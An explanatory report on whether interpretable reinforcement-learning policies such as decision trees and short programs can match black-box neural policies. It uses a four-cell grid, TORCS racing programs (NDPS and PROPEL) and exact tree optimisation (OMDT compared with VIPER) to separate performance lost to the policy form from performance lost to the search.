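# Can an interpretable reinforcement-learning policy match a black-box policy, and can a modeller tell in advance?

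## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state it can be in. In much recent work the policy is a deep neural network, and nobody can follow how it gets from a state to an action. Networks of this kind have mastered Go and a range of Atari games. But a policy can also be a decision tree with a handful of tests, a list of if-then rules, a linear formula or a short program, and a person can work out by hand what it will do and why. This report asks whether an interpretable policy like these can earn as much reward as a network, and whether anyone can tell beforehand that such a policy exists. Neither question has a general answer so far.

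### States, rewards and value

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the management of Type 1 diabetes to illustrate reinforcement learning. The state is the information available to the controller about the patient, such as glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. The action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise. Each dose affects the patient's state at the next decision, so the dose with the highest immediate reward may not be the best choice over time.

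A Markov decision process (MDP) puts this in mathematical form. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action fix the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. The return of a policy π is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

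J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over the starting state and chance events along the way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a small example of discounting in which γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore gives a higher value to policies that reach the reward sooner.

The value V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onward. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest optimal Q. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that can be written as a fixed table from states to actions, but the table may not compress into a form that a person can easily read.

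When there are too many states to list in a table, deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate the policy or the value function, which results in black-box policies.

### What counts as interpretable

The field has no agreed definition of an interpretable policy. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that meets domain-specific constraints that make it easier for humans to understand. For a policy, the natural constraint is that a person can trace each decision from state to action.

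Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish the effort of reproducing one decision from the effort of reading the whole policy. They rewrote policies of several kinds as step-by-step arithmetic, so that software libraries didn't hide any of the computation. One of their examples controls a car that has to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the highest score, which requires six multiplications, some additions and a comparison. They then measured how long each policy took to produce an action, as a stand-in for the effort of reproducing a decision, and its size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the policy. Trees came out as more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time, but a compact network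 could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. A single decision follows only one path through a tree, while reading the whole tree means going through every branch.

The question "is there an interpretable policy?" becomes definite only when somebody names the policy class, meaning the set of policies allowed, such as all decision trees of depth 3 on a given list of features. Without a size limit the question is trivial, at least when the states are finite in number and the features tell them apart, because a large enough tree can then reproduce any policy. Where to put the limit is a matter of judgement. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents a method for learning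 scheduling policies as programs, reports that deeper programs make stronger policies but that people struggle to understand large ones, and caps the depth at 4. A cap of 3 or 6 would define a different class and might change the answer.

The input features matter just as much. A short rule about where the ball is in a video game is readable, but a short rule about the brightness of pixel 4,071 is not, and it would probably play badly too. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that interpretable policies need meaningful inputs, i.e. objects in the image rather than pixels. Somebody has to supply those objects, and that work is easy to overlook when a small decision tree plays well.

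There are two main ways to get a readable policy. Imitation, or distillation, trains a simple policy to copy the actions of a black-box teacher. Direct optimisation uses no teacher and chooses the simple policy by the reward it earns. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy and 54 whose policy is itself readable. The decision tree that copies a network most faithfully may not be the tree that earns the most reward, so when imitation produces a poor tree, a better one may still exist.

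### Challenge 10.2 and the burden of proof

Interpretable reinforcement learning is the last of ten grand challenges in the survey by Rudin and colleagues. The second part of that challenge, 10.2, is the question of what assumptions guarantee that an interpretable policy exists that is as accurate as the more complicated black box. Their example is a rule-based program for driving a simulated racing car, which did somewhat worse than the network it imitated. One explanation they offer is that the program was a post-hoc approximation of the network, and a program optimised for reward from the start might have done better. The other is that there may be no sparse rule-based policy that performs well on that task. A modeller who sees only the lower score cannot tell which explanation is right. They write that it would help to have a simple test to run before anyone develops an algorithm to find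 the policy. They suggest something like the measures that exist for ordinary prediction of the size of the Rashomon set, the set of good models for a problem. Three years later, the workshop paper by Kohler and colleagues still listed among its open topics whether every interpretable Markov decision process (MDP) has an interpretable solution.

The answer matters for regulation as well as for how researchers spend their time. Rudin suggested a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules on age, sex and prior offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She also suggested a weaker version, which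 would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. She conceded that the mandate, if applied too broadly, could deter companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

Her cases are predictions rather than policies, but the same reasoning applies, and much depends on who has the burden of proof. Producing an interpretable equivalent is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every member of the class, which a failed search does not do. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues restate the proposal so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used in high-stakes settings. That seems right, though part of the reason is that such proofs are hard to produce even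 when the claim is true. If critics had the burden instead, many black boxes would stay in use because nobody had searched well enough for an alternative. A reliable way to tell in advance whether an interpretable equivalent exists would matter under either rule.

### Matching, and the two gaps

An interpretable policy matches a black-box policy if its return falls short by no more than a stated tolerance, ε. The choice of ε, or of any pass mark, can change the conclusion. Kohler and colleagues, for example, lowered some of the standard pass marks for counting a task as solved. For one simulated hopping robot, the default was 3,800, but their expert neural network reached only 2,200, so they set the pass mark at 2,000.

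The same example shows why matching the black box is different from matching the optimum. A trained network may fall well short of the best possible policy, and a tree that only matches a mediocre network is mediocre too. A tree can also outperform the network it learned from. In large problems nobody knows the optimum, so the network is usually the only benchmark available, but in small ones modellers can calculate the optimum exactly.

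Suppose a readable policy falls short of the black box. Write Π for the interpretable class. The shortfall then divides exactly into two parts:

J(black box) − J(policy found) = [J(black box) − J(best in Π)] + [J(best in Π) − J(policy found)]

The first bracket is the expressiveness gap, the performance lost by restricting the form of the policy. The second is the search gap, the performance lost by not finding the best policy of that form. The identity holds because the middle quantity cancels, and it separates the two explanations in challenge 10.2. The search gap can never be negative, but the expressiveness gap can be if the black box is poor enough. To measure against the optimum instead, one adds a third term for the difference in performance between the optimum and the black box.

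The same division is familiar from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Rudin complains that when an algorithm does not aim for an optimal solution, one cannot tell whether poor performance comes from the algorithm or from constraints too tight to fit the data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) splits a classifier's error into the smallest error any model in the class achieves on the training data, an optimisation error, and a generalisation error for the difference between the training data and the world. The identity above has no generalisation term because it uses true expected returns, but the term is needed whenever someone estimates a return from a limited set of records, as in medicine.

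Only the left-hand side is easy to measure, by running both policies and subtracting their returns. The split depends on the return of the best policy in the class, which is normally unknown. However, that policy is at least as good as any found so far in the class, so the smallest shortfall on record is an upper limit on the expressiveness gap. Each better policy lowers that limit. A lower limit requires either an exhaustive search or a proof about the whole class.

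### Four cells

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a two-by-two grid world small enough to analyse fully by hand. The agent starts in any of the four cells with equal probability and can move right, left, up or down; a move into a wall leaves it in place. The bottom-right cell is the goal. Once there, the agent stays and collects a reward of 1 at every step. All other moves earn nothing. The state consists of two coordinates, x and y, with x ≤ 1 in the left column and y ≤ 1 in the bottom row.

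With γ = 0.99, the optimal return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 when starting at the goal, 99 from one move away, and 98.01 from two moves away. Two cells are one move away and one is two moves away, so the average optimal return over the four cells is (100 + 99 + 99 + 98.01)/4, or about 99.0.

A tree with no test always repeats one action. "Always right" succeeds from the bottom-left cell and from the goal, but from either cell in the top row it gets stuck in the cell above the goal. Its return is (100 + 99 + 0 + 0)/4 = 49.75. "Always down" has the same return but reaches the goal from the top-right cell instead of the bottom-left one, so which policy is better depends on where the agent tends to start. This dependence is typical of restricted policy classes, whereas an unrestricted optimal policy is best from every state.

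One test repairs the damage. If x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise go down. This tree takes a shortest path from all four cells and is optimal. The table sets it beside some alternatives, with the optimal policy in the role of the black box. (The paper scores its trees in a modified problem where each test uses up a time step, so its figures for trees with tests differ from these plain returns.)

| Policy class | Policy found | Starts that reach the goal | Return | Expressiveness gap | Search gap |
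|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Always right | 2 of 4 | 49.75 | 49.25 | 0 |
| One test on x or y | x ≤ 1: right, otherwise down | 4 of 4 | 99.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One test on x or y | x ≤ 1: right, otherwise left | 2 of 4 | 49.75 | 0 | 49.25 |
| Any tree that sees only x − y | x − y ≤ −0.5: down, otherwise right | 3 of 4 | 74.25 | 24.75 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same return and the same shortfall, but for opposite reasons. No tree without tests can do better than "always right", so searching further among such trees would be useless. The third tree has the right form but the wrong action in one leaf. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell which modeller should keep searching.

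The last row is a variation on the original problem in which the tree's only input is the difference between the coordinates. This difference is the same for the bottom-left and top-right cells, but the optimal move is right in one and down in the other. Any tree using only this input gives the same move for both cells, so none is optimal, however large the size limit.

The grid also shows why raw returns are a poor basis for a tolerance. An agent that picks one of the four moves at random soon reaches the goal, and its return of about 95.3 is 96% of the optimum, so a tolerance of 5% would count it as a match. Normalised return avoids this by rescaling returns so that the random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. On that scale, the "always right" policy scores about −12, because it gets stuck for ever and its return is far lower than the random policy's.

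Only 32 trees with one test exist here (two possible tests, and four actions for each of the two leaves), so one can list them all. Two are optimal: the one in the table, and the one that goes right when y ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Even with so few candidates, most of the training runs in which Kohler and colleagues optimised trees directly for reward found neither optimal tree.

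## A racing-car program that drove worse than the network it copied

The racing program in challenge 10.2 comes from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* by Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), who wanted to replace a neural-network driver with a short program that people can read. They called the framework PIRL and the search method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), and tested both in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. The program they found completed its laps but took 13% longer than the network on an easy track and 45% longer on a harder one.

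### The language and the template

At each time step, the policy takes readings from 29 sensors and sets the car's acceleration and steering. It is written in a small language made up of numbers, basic operations such as addition and comparison, and two functions that look up past readings. "Peek" returns a single reading, usually the latest, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding them.

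This language contains far too many programs to search, so the user also supplies a template, called a sketch, that restricts their shape. The TORCS template allows if-then statements that switch between PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller tries to hold a sensor reading at a target. If the error is the target minus the reading, then

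output = c₁ × (latest error) + c₂ × (sum of the last five errors) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

The first term pushes towards the target, the second corrects an error that persists, and the third resists sudden changes. The search chooses the sensors, the targets, the coefficients and the conditions for switching, and each program can have at most five nested if-statements. The programs that fit this template make up the policy class Π, and choosing the template required knowing beforehand that PID controllers can drive a car.

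### The search for the closest program

The teacher is a network trained with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions such as steering angles. NDPS looks for a program e that acts as much like the network N as possible, by minimising

d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

The sum runs over a set H of sensor histories h. Verma and colleagues preferred this target because the reward depends on a whole lap and can change erratically when the program changes, whereas the distance compares one action at a time. The search works as follows:

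1. The network drives a lap, which supplies the first histories in H.
2. NDPS builds a pool of programs that act much like the network on H, tries each in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. NDPS adds histories from that lap to H, together with the actions the network would have taken.
4. NDPS generates programs with a similar structure, giving priority to shorter ones, and tunes their numbers. It keeps the program closest to the network on H.
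5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 matters because a program needs to learn how to recover when it drifts towards a wall, and the network's own laps may contain no examples of this. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could complete a lap of either training track. The search also failed on both tracks without the template.

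### A learned program

This is the acceleration program for Aalborg, the harder track, rewritten in plain notation. Position is 0 on the centre line and ±1 at the edges of the road, and RPM is engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

```
if position is between −0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − RPM)
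             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
```

The steering program is a single PID controller with the centre line as its target and coefficients of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98.

Anyone can work out the program's decisions by hand. If the car is off-centre and its engine speed has held steady at 0.35, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.20. Reading the program also suggests why it is slow. On a road ten metres wide, the higher target applies only within 5 millimetres of the centre line, so the target is the same moderate engine speed almost all the way round. The program doesn't measure the distance to the next bend, so it can't speed up on a straight and brake in time for the corner. The template allows conditions on any of the 29 sensors, but the search, which favoured short programs, produced one that uses only two.

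### Lap times and crashes in 2018

Verma and colleagues trained a network and a program on each of two tracks, then tested each on tracks it had not been trained on. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Track | Trained on | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | same track | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| Aalborg | same track | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| CG track 2 | CG-Speedway-1 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
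| E-Road | CG-Speedway-1 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Alpine 2 | Aalborg | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen | Aalborg | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The average reward per time step shows the same pattern on the training tracks. The program earned 115.32 against the network's 118.39 on CG-Speedway-1, but only 54.91 against 71.23 on Aalborg. "Somewhat worse" is therefore a fair description of the result on CG-Speedway-1 but understates the gap on Aalborg.

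The program did better on other measures. Its steering varied much less than the network's, and it coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it relies on each returned nothing about half the time, it drove 1,477 metres on Aalborg before crashing, compared with 71 metres for the network. Verma and colleagues could also prove limits on how abruptly the program's actions change, which the verification tools of 2018 could not do for a network of that size.

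### Two explanations and their predictions

Challenge 10.2 gives two possible explanations, a search gap left by imitation and an expressiveness gap due to the template. Optimizing the program for reward instead of similarity to the network could help distinguish them. If imitation is the cause, a program of the same form should catch up with the network. If the template is the cause, the program may improve for a while but must level off short of the network, whatever the method. Catching up would confirm the first explanation, but levelling off wouldn't confirm the second, because a search can also get stuck.

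The 2018 experiments include clear cases of a search gap. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that took 2:07.09 on CG-Speedway-1, about twice as long as the NDPS program, and no program that finished a lap of Aalborg. Optimising for reward from the start, which Rudin and colleagues thought might work better, did much worse with the search methods Verma and colleagues had. These results are weak evidence about the class of programs, because it also contained the faster NDPS program.

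Verma and colleagues also tested their programs on driving an underpowered car out of a valley, where each time step loses one point. When they tuned the programs' numbers with a logic solver, the score was −108.06, which passes the standard mark of −110. When they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next values to try, programs in the same language scored only −143.86. The network scored −84.73. For TORCS they used only Bayesian optimisation, because the solver doesn't scale well to continuous actions. They attribute Bayesian optimisation's poor score on the valley task partly to the small number of possible actions there, so it may have worked better on the racing car.

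### Why the best copy may not be the best driver

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, explains why imitation can go wrong even when the copy is very accurate. He builds on a dilemma that Zhou described in 2004 for ordinary prediction. Fidelity is how closely a simple model agrees with a black box, and accuracy is how often the simple model is right. Wherever the black box makes a mistake, the simple model loses accuracy if it copies the mistake and fidelity if it corrects it.

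A Markov decision process has no list of correct actions, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected return. Two policies can act quite differently and earn the same return, and a few differences can ruin a policy if they occur in the wrong states. Both can happen in the four-cell grid. One optimal tree, used here as the teacher, goes right in the left column and down in the right column. The other optimal tree goes right in the bottom row and down in the top row, so it earns the same return but agrees with the teacher in only two of the four cells. A copy that differs from the teacher only in the top-right cell, where it goes right and hits the wall, agrees in three cells. Its return is 49.75 instead of 99.00, because the agent gets stuck from both starts in the top row.

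Fidelity also depends on the states where it is measured. A small error can take the copy into states that the teacher never visits, where further errors are likely, a problem known as covariate shift. Fidelity can therefore differ a good deal between the teacher's states and the copy's own. Step 3 of NDPS adds states that the copy visits, and the search fails without this step, which suggests that those states matter a lot.

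Bewley gives examples from earlier studies. In one driving task, the largest decision trees agreed with the teacher on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a Mario game, a tree trained for fidelity levelled off at about 30% less reward than its teacher, and increasing its depth from 6 to 7 made no difference. That plateau shows only where copying stopped helping, though a modeller might mistake it for an expressiveness gap.

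He advises choosing one aim. Someone who wants to understand a network that will stay in use should maximise fidelity, and someone who wants to replace it should maximise return and treat the network as a stepping stone. Verma and colleagues wanted a replacement, so by his standard the final program should drive as well as possible, and its resemblance to the network was useful only for guiding the search.

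### Improving the program for reward

A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) described a follow-up method called PROPEL, which alternates between training for reward and imitation. It holds the current program π fixed and adds the output of a neural network f, scaled by a small number λ, so the combined policy is π(s) + λf(s). It trains f to increase the reward, which is possible because networks, unlike programs with if-statements, change smoothly with their parameters. It then searches for a program that imitates the combined policy, and repeats the process from that program. Each combined policy drives slightly better than the current program but stays close to it, so it should be easier to copy than a network trained without regard to the template.

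Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times with different random seeds and reported the median lap time in seconds. PROPEL normally started from a simple hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. An appendix reports runs that started from a trained network, as NDPS does. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their lap times.

| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|
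| Network | 78.82 | 89.71 | 101.06 |
| NDPS program | 108.25 | 126.80 | 163.25 |
| PROPEL program, hand-written start | 93.67 | 119.17 | 147.28 |
| PROPEL program, network start | 97.76 | 108.06 | 140.48 |
| Share of gap closed, hand-written start | 50% | 21% | 26% |
| Share of gap closed, network start | 36% | 51% | 37% |

So between a fifth and a half of the shortfall, and possibly more, was a search gap. On Aalborg, PROPEL found programs only 39 seconds slower than the median network, so the template can account for at most 39 seconds of the original 62-second gap.

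PROPEL removed most of the shortfall on two simpler control tasks, so the shortfall there came mainly from the search. On a version of the valley task with continuous actions, the network scored 97.16, the NDPS program 66.98 and the PROPEL program 95.63, which closes 95% of the gap. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, PROPEL closed 82%.

Decision trees did better still on the racetracks. PROPEL trees matched the network on G-Track, with a lap of 78.33 seconds, and beat it on E-Road, with 79.39. On Aalborg they took 109.83 seconds, 9 seconds longer than the network. The trees belong to a different policy class from the PID programs, so their speed doesn't show that the PID template contains an equally fast program. A large tree may also be harder to read than two PID controllers.

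PROPEL also crashed less when it started from the hand-written controller. Those programs failed to finish a lap in 16% of runs on each track, while the network and the NDPS programs both failed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine 2. When PROPEL started from the network, it failed as often as the network did. Much of the gain in reliability on these tracks therefore came from the hand-written controller.

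Verma and colleagues also proved a bound on how far PROPEL falls short of the best program in the class. If J is the expected cost of a policy (so lower is better), π₁ to π_T are the programs from T rounds, and π* is the best program, then

E[ average of J(π₁), …, J(π_T) ] − J(π*) = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β )

Here ε is the imitation error in each round, σ and β measure the noise and bias in the estimated direction of improvement, and O means "up to a constant factor". The left-hand side is an average search gap, so the theorem is about how well PROPEL searches and doesn't establish whether the best program can match the network. The theorem also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, which roughly means that it has no false low points where a search could get stuck. Bewley describes expected return as generally highly nonconvex, so we can't use the bound to judge how close the Aalborg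 program came to the best one.

Newer methods can still lose performance in the search for a program. Some train a smooth approximation of a program and convert it into a discrete one at the end. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) report in *DiPRL* that this conversion can discard branches and numbers that training had optimised, which lowers performance. Their method instead pushes the approximation towards a discrete program during training.

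### Unseen tracks and a more cautious network

The 2018 results on unseen tracks seemed to favour programs strongly. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler cause: the programs drove more slowly, so they were less likely to come off at a sharp bend. They tested this by changing the network's reward, which was

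β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the others penalise driving across it or away from the centre. The original reward has β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β = 0.5, which halves the reward for speed and leaves the penalties unchanged.

Most of the cautious networks never learned to complete their training track, with 17 of 30 failing on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. Those that did learn were slower on the training tracks, at 1:17 on CG-Speedway-1 and 2:24 on Aalborg, but most could also complete tracks they had not trained on. Of the 13 that learned CG-Speedway-1, 10 completed CG track 2 and 9 completed E-Road, in average times a few seconds slower than the program's. All four that learned Aalborg completed both of its test tracks. They took 3:13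 on Alpine 2, close to the program's time, and 2:46 on Ruudskogen, over half a minute faster than the program.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also crash on unseen tracks if they were better optimised for speed. The 2019 results fit this but don't prove it. The network usually finished on three training tracks, and pairing each with four test tracks gives 12 combinations. The PROPEL programs usually finished the test track in five of these, the faster PROPEL trees in three and the network in two.

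The new reward also affects whether the program matches the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the 2018 program is about 15 seconds faster than the average cautious network, so a modeller who used that network as the benchmark would have found no shortfall in lap time. On Aalborg, the program is still 14 seconds slower.

A later version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, separates two requirements for good performance in unseen, or out-of-distribution (OOD), conditions. The policy class must contain a policy that generalises ("expressivity"), and the learning process must be able to find it ("discoverability"). This is the distinction between the expressiveness gap and the search gap, but here the network had the search problem.

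### Faster drivers

The 2018 network did not drive especially fast. *Artificial Intelligence in Racing Games*, a set of lecture slides by Loiacono, lists TORCS lap times for computer-optimised racing lines, which a conventionally programmed controller would follow. On the Aalborg track, the listed time is 69.9 seconds, compared with 109.66 for the network. The comparison is rough because these lines were optimised for each track in advance and the car may have been different, but a gap of 40 seconds leaves plenty of room for a policy to beat the network.

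Hand-designed controllers can also drive without a map of the track. Bonyadi, Michalewicz and colleagues describe one in *Ahura*. It has five modules and 23 parameters, which they tuned through simulated driving rather than by copying a network. The controller uses distance sensors to estimate the angle of the next bend and chooses a safe speed before the car gets there, which the Aalborg program cannot do. Each step is an explicit formula, although the whole controller is much longer than a pair of PID controllers. Similar controllers won several TORCS competitions between 2008 and 2011.

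Learned drivers have also improved since the 2018 network. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a policy that beat an expert human at racing radio-controlled cars. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, presents a single policy that can drive cars it did not see in training in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A program that matched the 2018 network might still drive much worse than policies like these.

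## Thirteen small problems and their best small decision trees

Nobody knows how fast the best program in the TORCS template could drive, so the two gaps there are known only within limits. In a small MDP with known transition probabilities and rewards, a computer can sometimes find the best tree of a given size and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer tried this on 13 small problems in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), turns the search for a tree into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

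### Counting visits

OMDT starts from a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are frequencies. Write f(s, a) for the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The program is

maximise Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to, for every state s,

Σₐ f(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) f(s′, a)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under action a. The sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a. The constraint requires the agent to leave a state as often as it starts or arrives there.

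In the four-cell grid, under the tree "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise go down", the agent visits each left-hand cell only when it starts there, so each has a frequency of 0.25. The top-right cell has a frequency of 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.4975, and solving the last equation gives 99.00 for the goal. Only the goal gives a reward, of 1 per visit, so the return is again 99.00.

An equivalent linear program solves for the value of each state. Vos and Verwer solved for frequencies instead, because frequencies directly show which actions a policy takes and so make those actions easier to restrict.

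### Forcing the policy to be a tree

Without further constraints, the program returns an optimal policy of any complexity. OMDT adds variables that must equal 0 or 1 and that describe a tree of fixed depth:

- Each decision node selects one feature and one threshold, and this choice determines whether each state goes left or right there.
- Each leaf selects one action.
- In every state, the policy takes the action of the leaf that the state reaches, and no other.
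- f(s, a) ≤ M × π(s, a), where π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and M = 1/(1 − γ).

The last constraint links the tree to the frequencies. If the tree doesn't choose an action in some state, that action's frequency in that state must be 0, so it can't add to the return. If the tree does choose it, the constraint has no effect, because no discounted count can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

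The rule about leaves is an if-then statement, and a linear program needs it as an inequality. For a leaf at depth 3, the inequality is

(tests at which the state goes towards the leaf) + (1 if the leaf selects a, otherwise 0) − 3 ≤ π(s, a)

The left-hand side equals 1 only when the state passes all three tests on the way to the leaf and the leaf selects a. Then π(s, a) must be 1. Otherwise the left-hand side is 0 or less and the inequality has no effect.

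One of the 13 problems, a 16-state grid called Frozenlake 4x4, needs 328 variables and 735 constraints for trees of depth 3. Tic-tac-toe needs 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints. Vos and Verwer estimate that even the 16-state grid has about 10¹⁰ possible trees, so it is not practical to list them all, as one can with the 32 one-test trees of the four-cell grid.

### A tree and an upper bound

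Solvers for such problems use branch and bound. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, so that a node can be half one test and half another. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, and its optimal value is at least as high as the return of any real tree. The solver then picks a variable, considers the cases 0 and 1 separately, and calculates an upper bound on the return for each. It discards any case whose bound is below the return of the best tree found so far.

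At any moment the solver therefore has a tree with return L and an upper bound U on the return of every tree in the class Π:

L ≤ J(best in Π) ≤ U

The expressiveness gap lies between J(black box) − U and J(black box) − L. If another method has found a tree with return J(π), that method's search gap lies between L − J(π) and U − J(π). When L and U are equal, both gaps are known exactly. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when the relative difference between L and U is below 0.01%.

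The two numbers can be useful even if they don't meet. If U is below J(black box) − ε, where ε is the tolerance, then no tree of that depth on those features matches the black box. But if the solver stops early, U may still be as high as the return of the unrestricted optimal policy, in which case it doesn't show whether a matching tree exists.

In 3D navigation, one of the 13 problems, a robot crosses a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 cells, each of which may make it disappear. The solver proved in about four minutes that the best tree of depth 2 scores 0.06 on the normalised scale, so no good tree of that size exists. The best tree of depth 3, however, scores 1.00, so a modeller who has ruled out good trees at one depth can infer very little about the next.

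### VIPER, the imitation method

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER extends DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010).

DAgger deals with covariate shift, the drift of a student into states that its teacher never visits. If a student errs with probability ε in the teacher's states, its total reward over T steps can fall short of the teacher's by an amount that grows as fast as T²ε. Like NDPS, DAgger collects the teacher's actions in the states the student reaches, and retrains the student on all the data so far. The shortfall is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the student's own states and u is the most reward that one wrong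 action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards.

VIPER also takes account of how much each state matters. It weights a state by the difference between the teacher's value there and the value of the worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In a state where every action leads to much the same return, the weight is close to 0. The method works as follows:

1. The teacher acts in the environment for several runs, and VIPER records each state with the teacher's action.
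2. VIPER draws a new sample from all the recorded pairs, choosing each with probability proportional to w(s).
3. It fits a decision tree to this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down, choosing one test at a time.
4. The new tree acts in the environment. VIPER adds the states it reaches to the data, labelled with the teacher's actions.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and VIPER returns the tree that performed best in validation.

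The weights can make trees much smaller. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score with a VIPER tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967.

They also proved a guarantee for a version of the method without trees. The student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most about Tε, where ε is the weighted copying error of the best policy in the student's class. This bound is weak for small trees, because ε is large whenever no small tree can copy the teacher well, even if one could match the teacher's return by acting differently. The proof also needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

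An example from the same paper shows how copying can favour the wrong policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns down just before the end, where it collects a reward of T. The right-hand end gives slightly less, T − α, with α below 1. The student has only two possible policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" differs from the teacher only at the turn but earns nothing, while "always right" disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Bastani and colleagues show that a loss based on the value of the student's actual choices ranks the two correctly. VIPER's simpler weights would not help here. Every state between the ends of the corridor has some action that forfeits the whole reward, so these states all have the same weight, and "always left" still makes fewer mistakes.

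### Scores at depth 3

For the main comparison, Vos and Verwer limited both methods to trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. They computed an unrestricted optimal policy for each problem and used it as VIPER's teacher, so this policy takes the place of the black box.

In the Frozenlake problems, the agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In the three system administrator problems, computers crash at random and the agent chooses which one to reboot. In another problem, a tiger has to catch an antelope that jumps away from it at random. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent plays at random. Each method ran three times on each problem, for up to two hours a run. The table gives average normalised returns, and the last two columns are differences between them.

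| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to proof | Expressiveness gap | VIPER's search gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 315 s | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,533 s | 0 | 0 |
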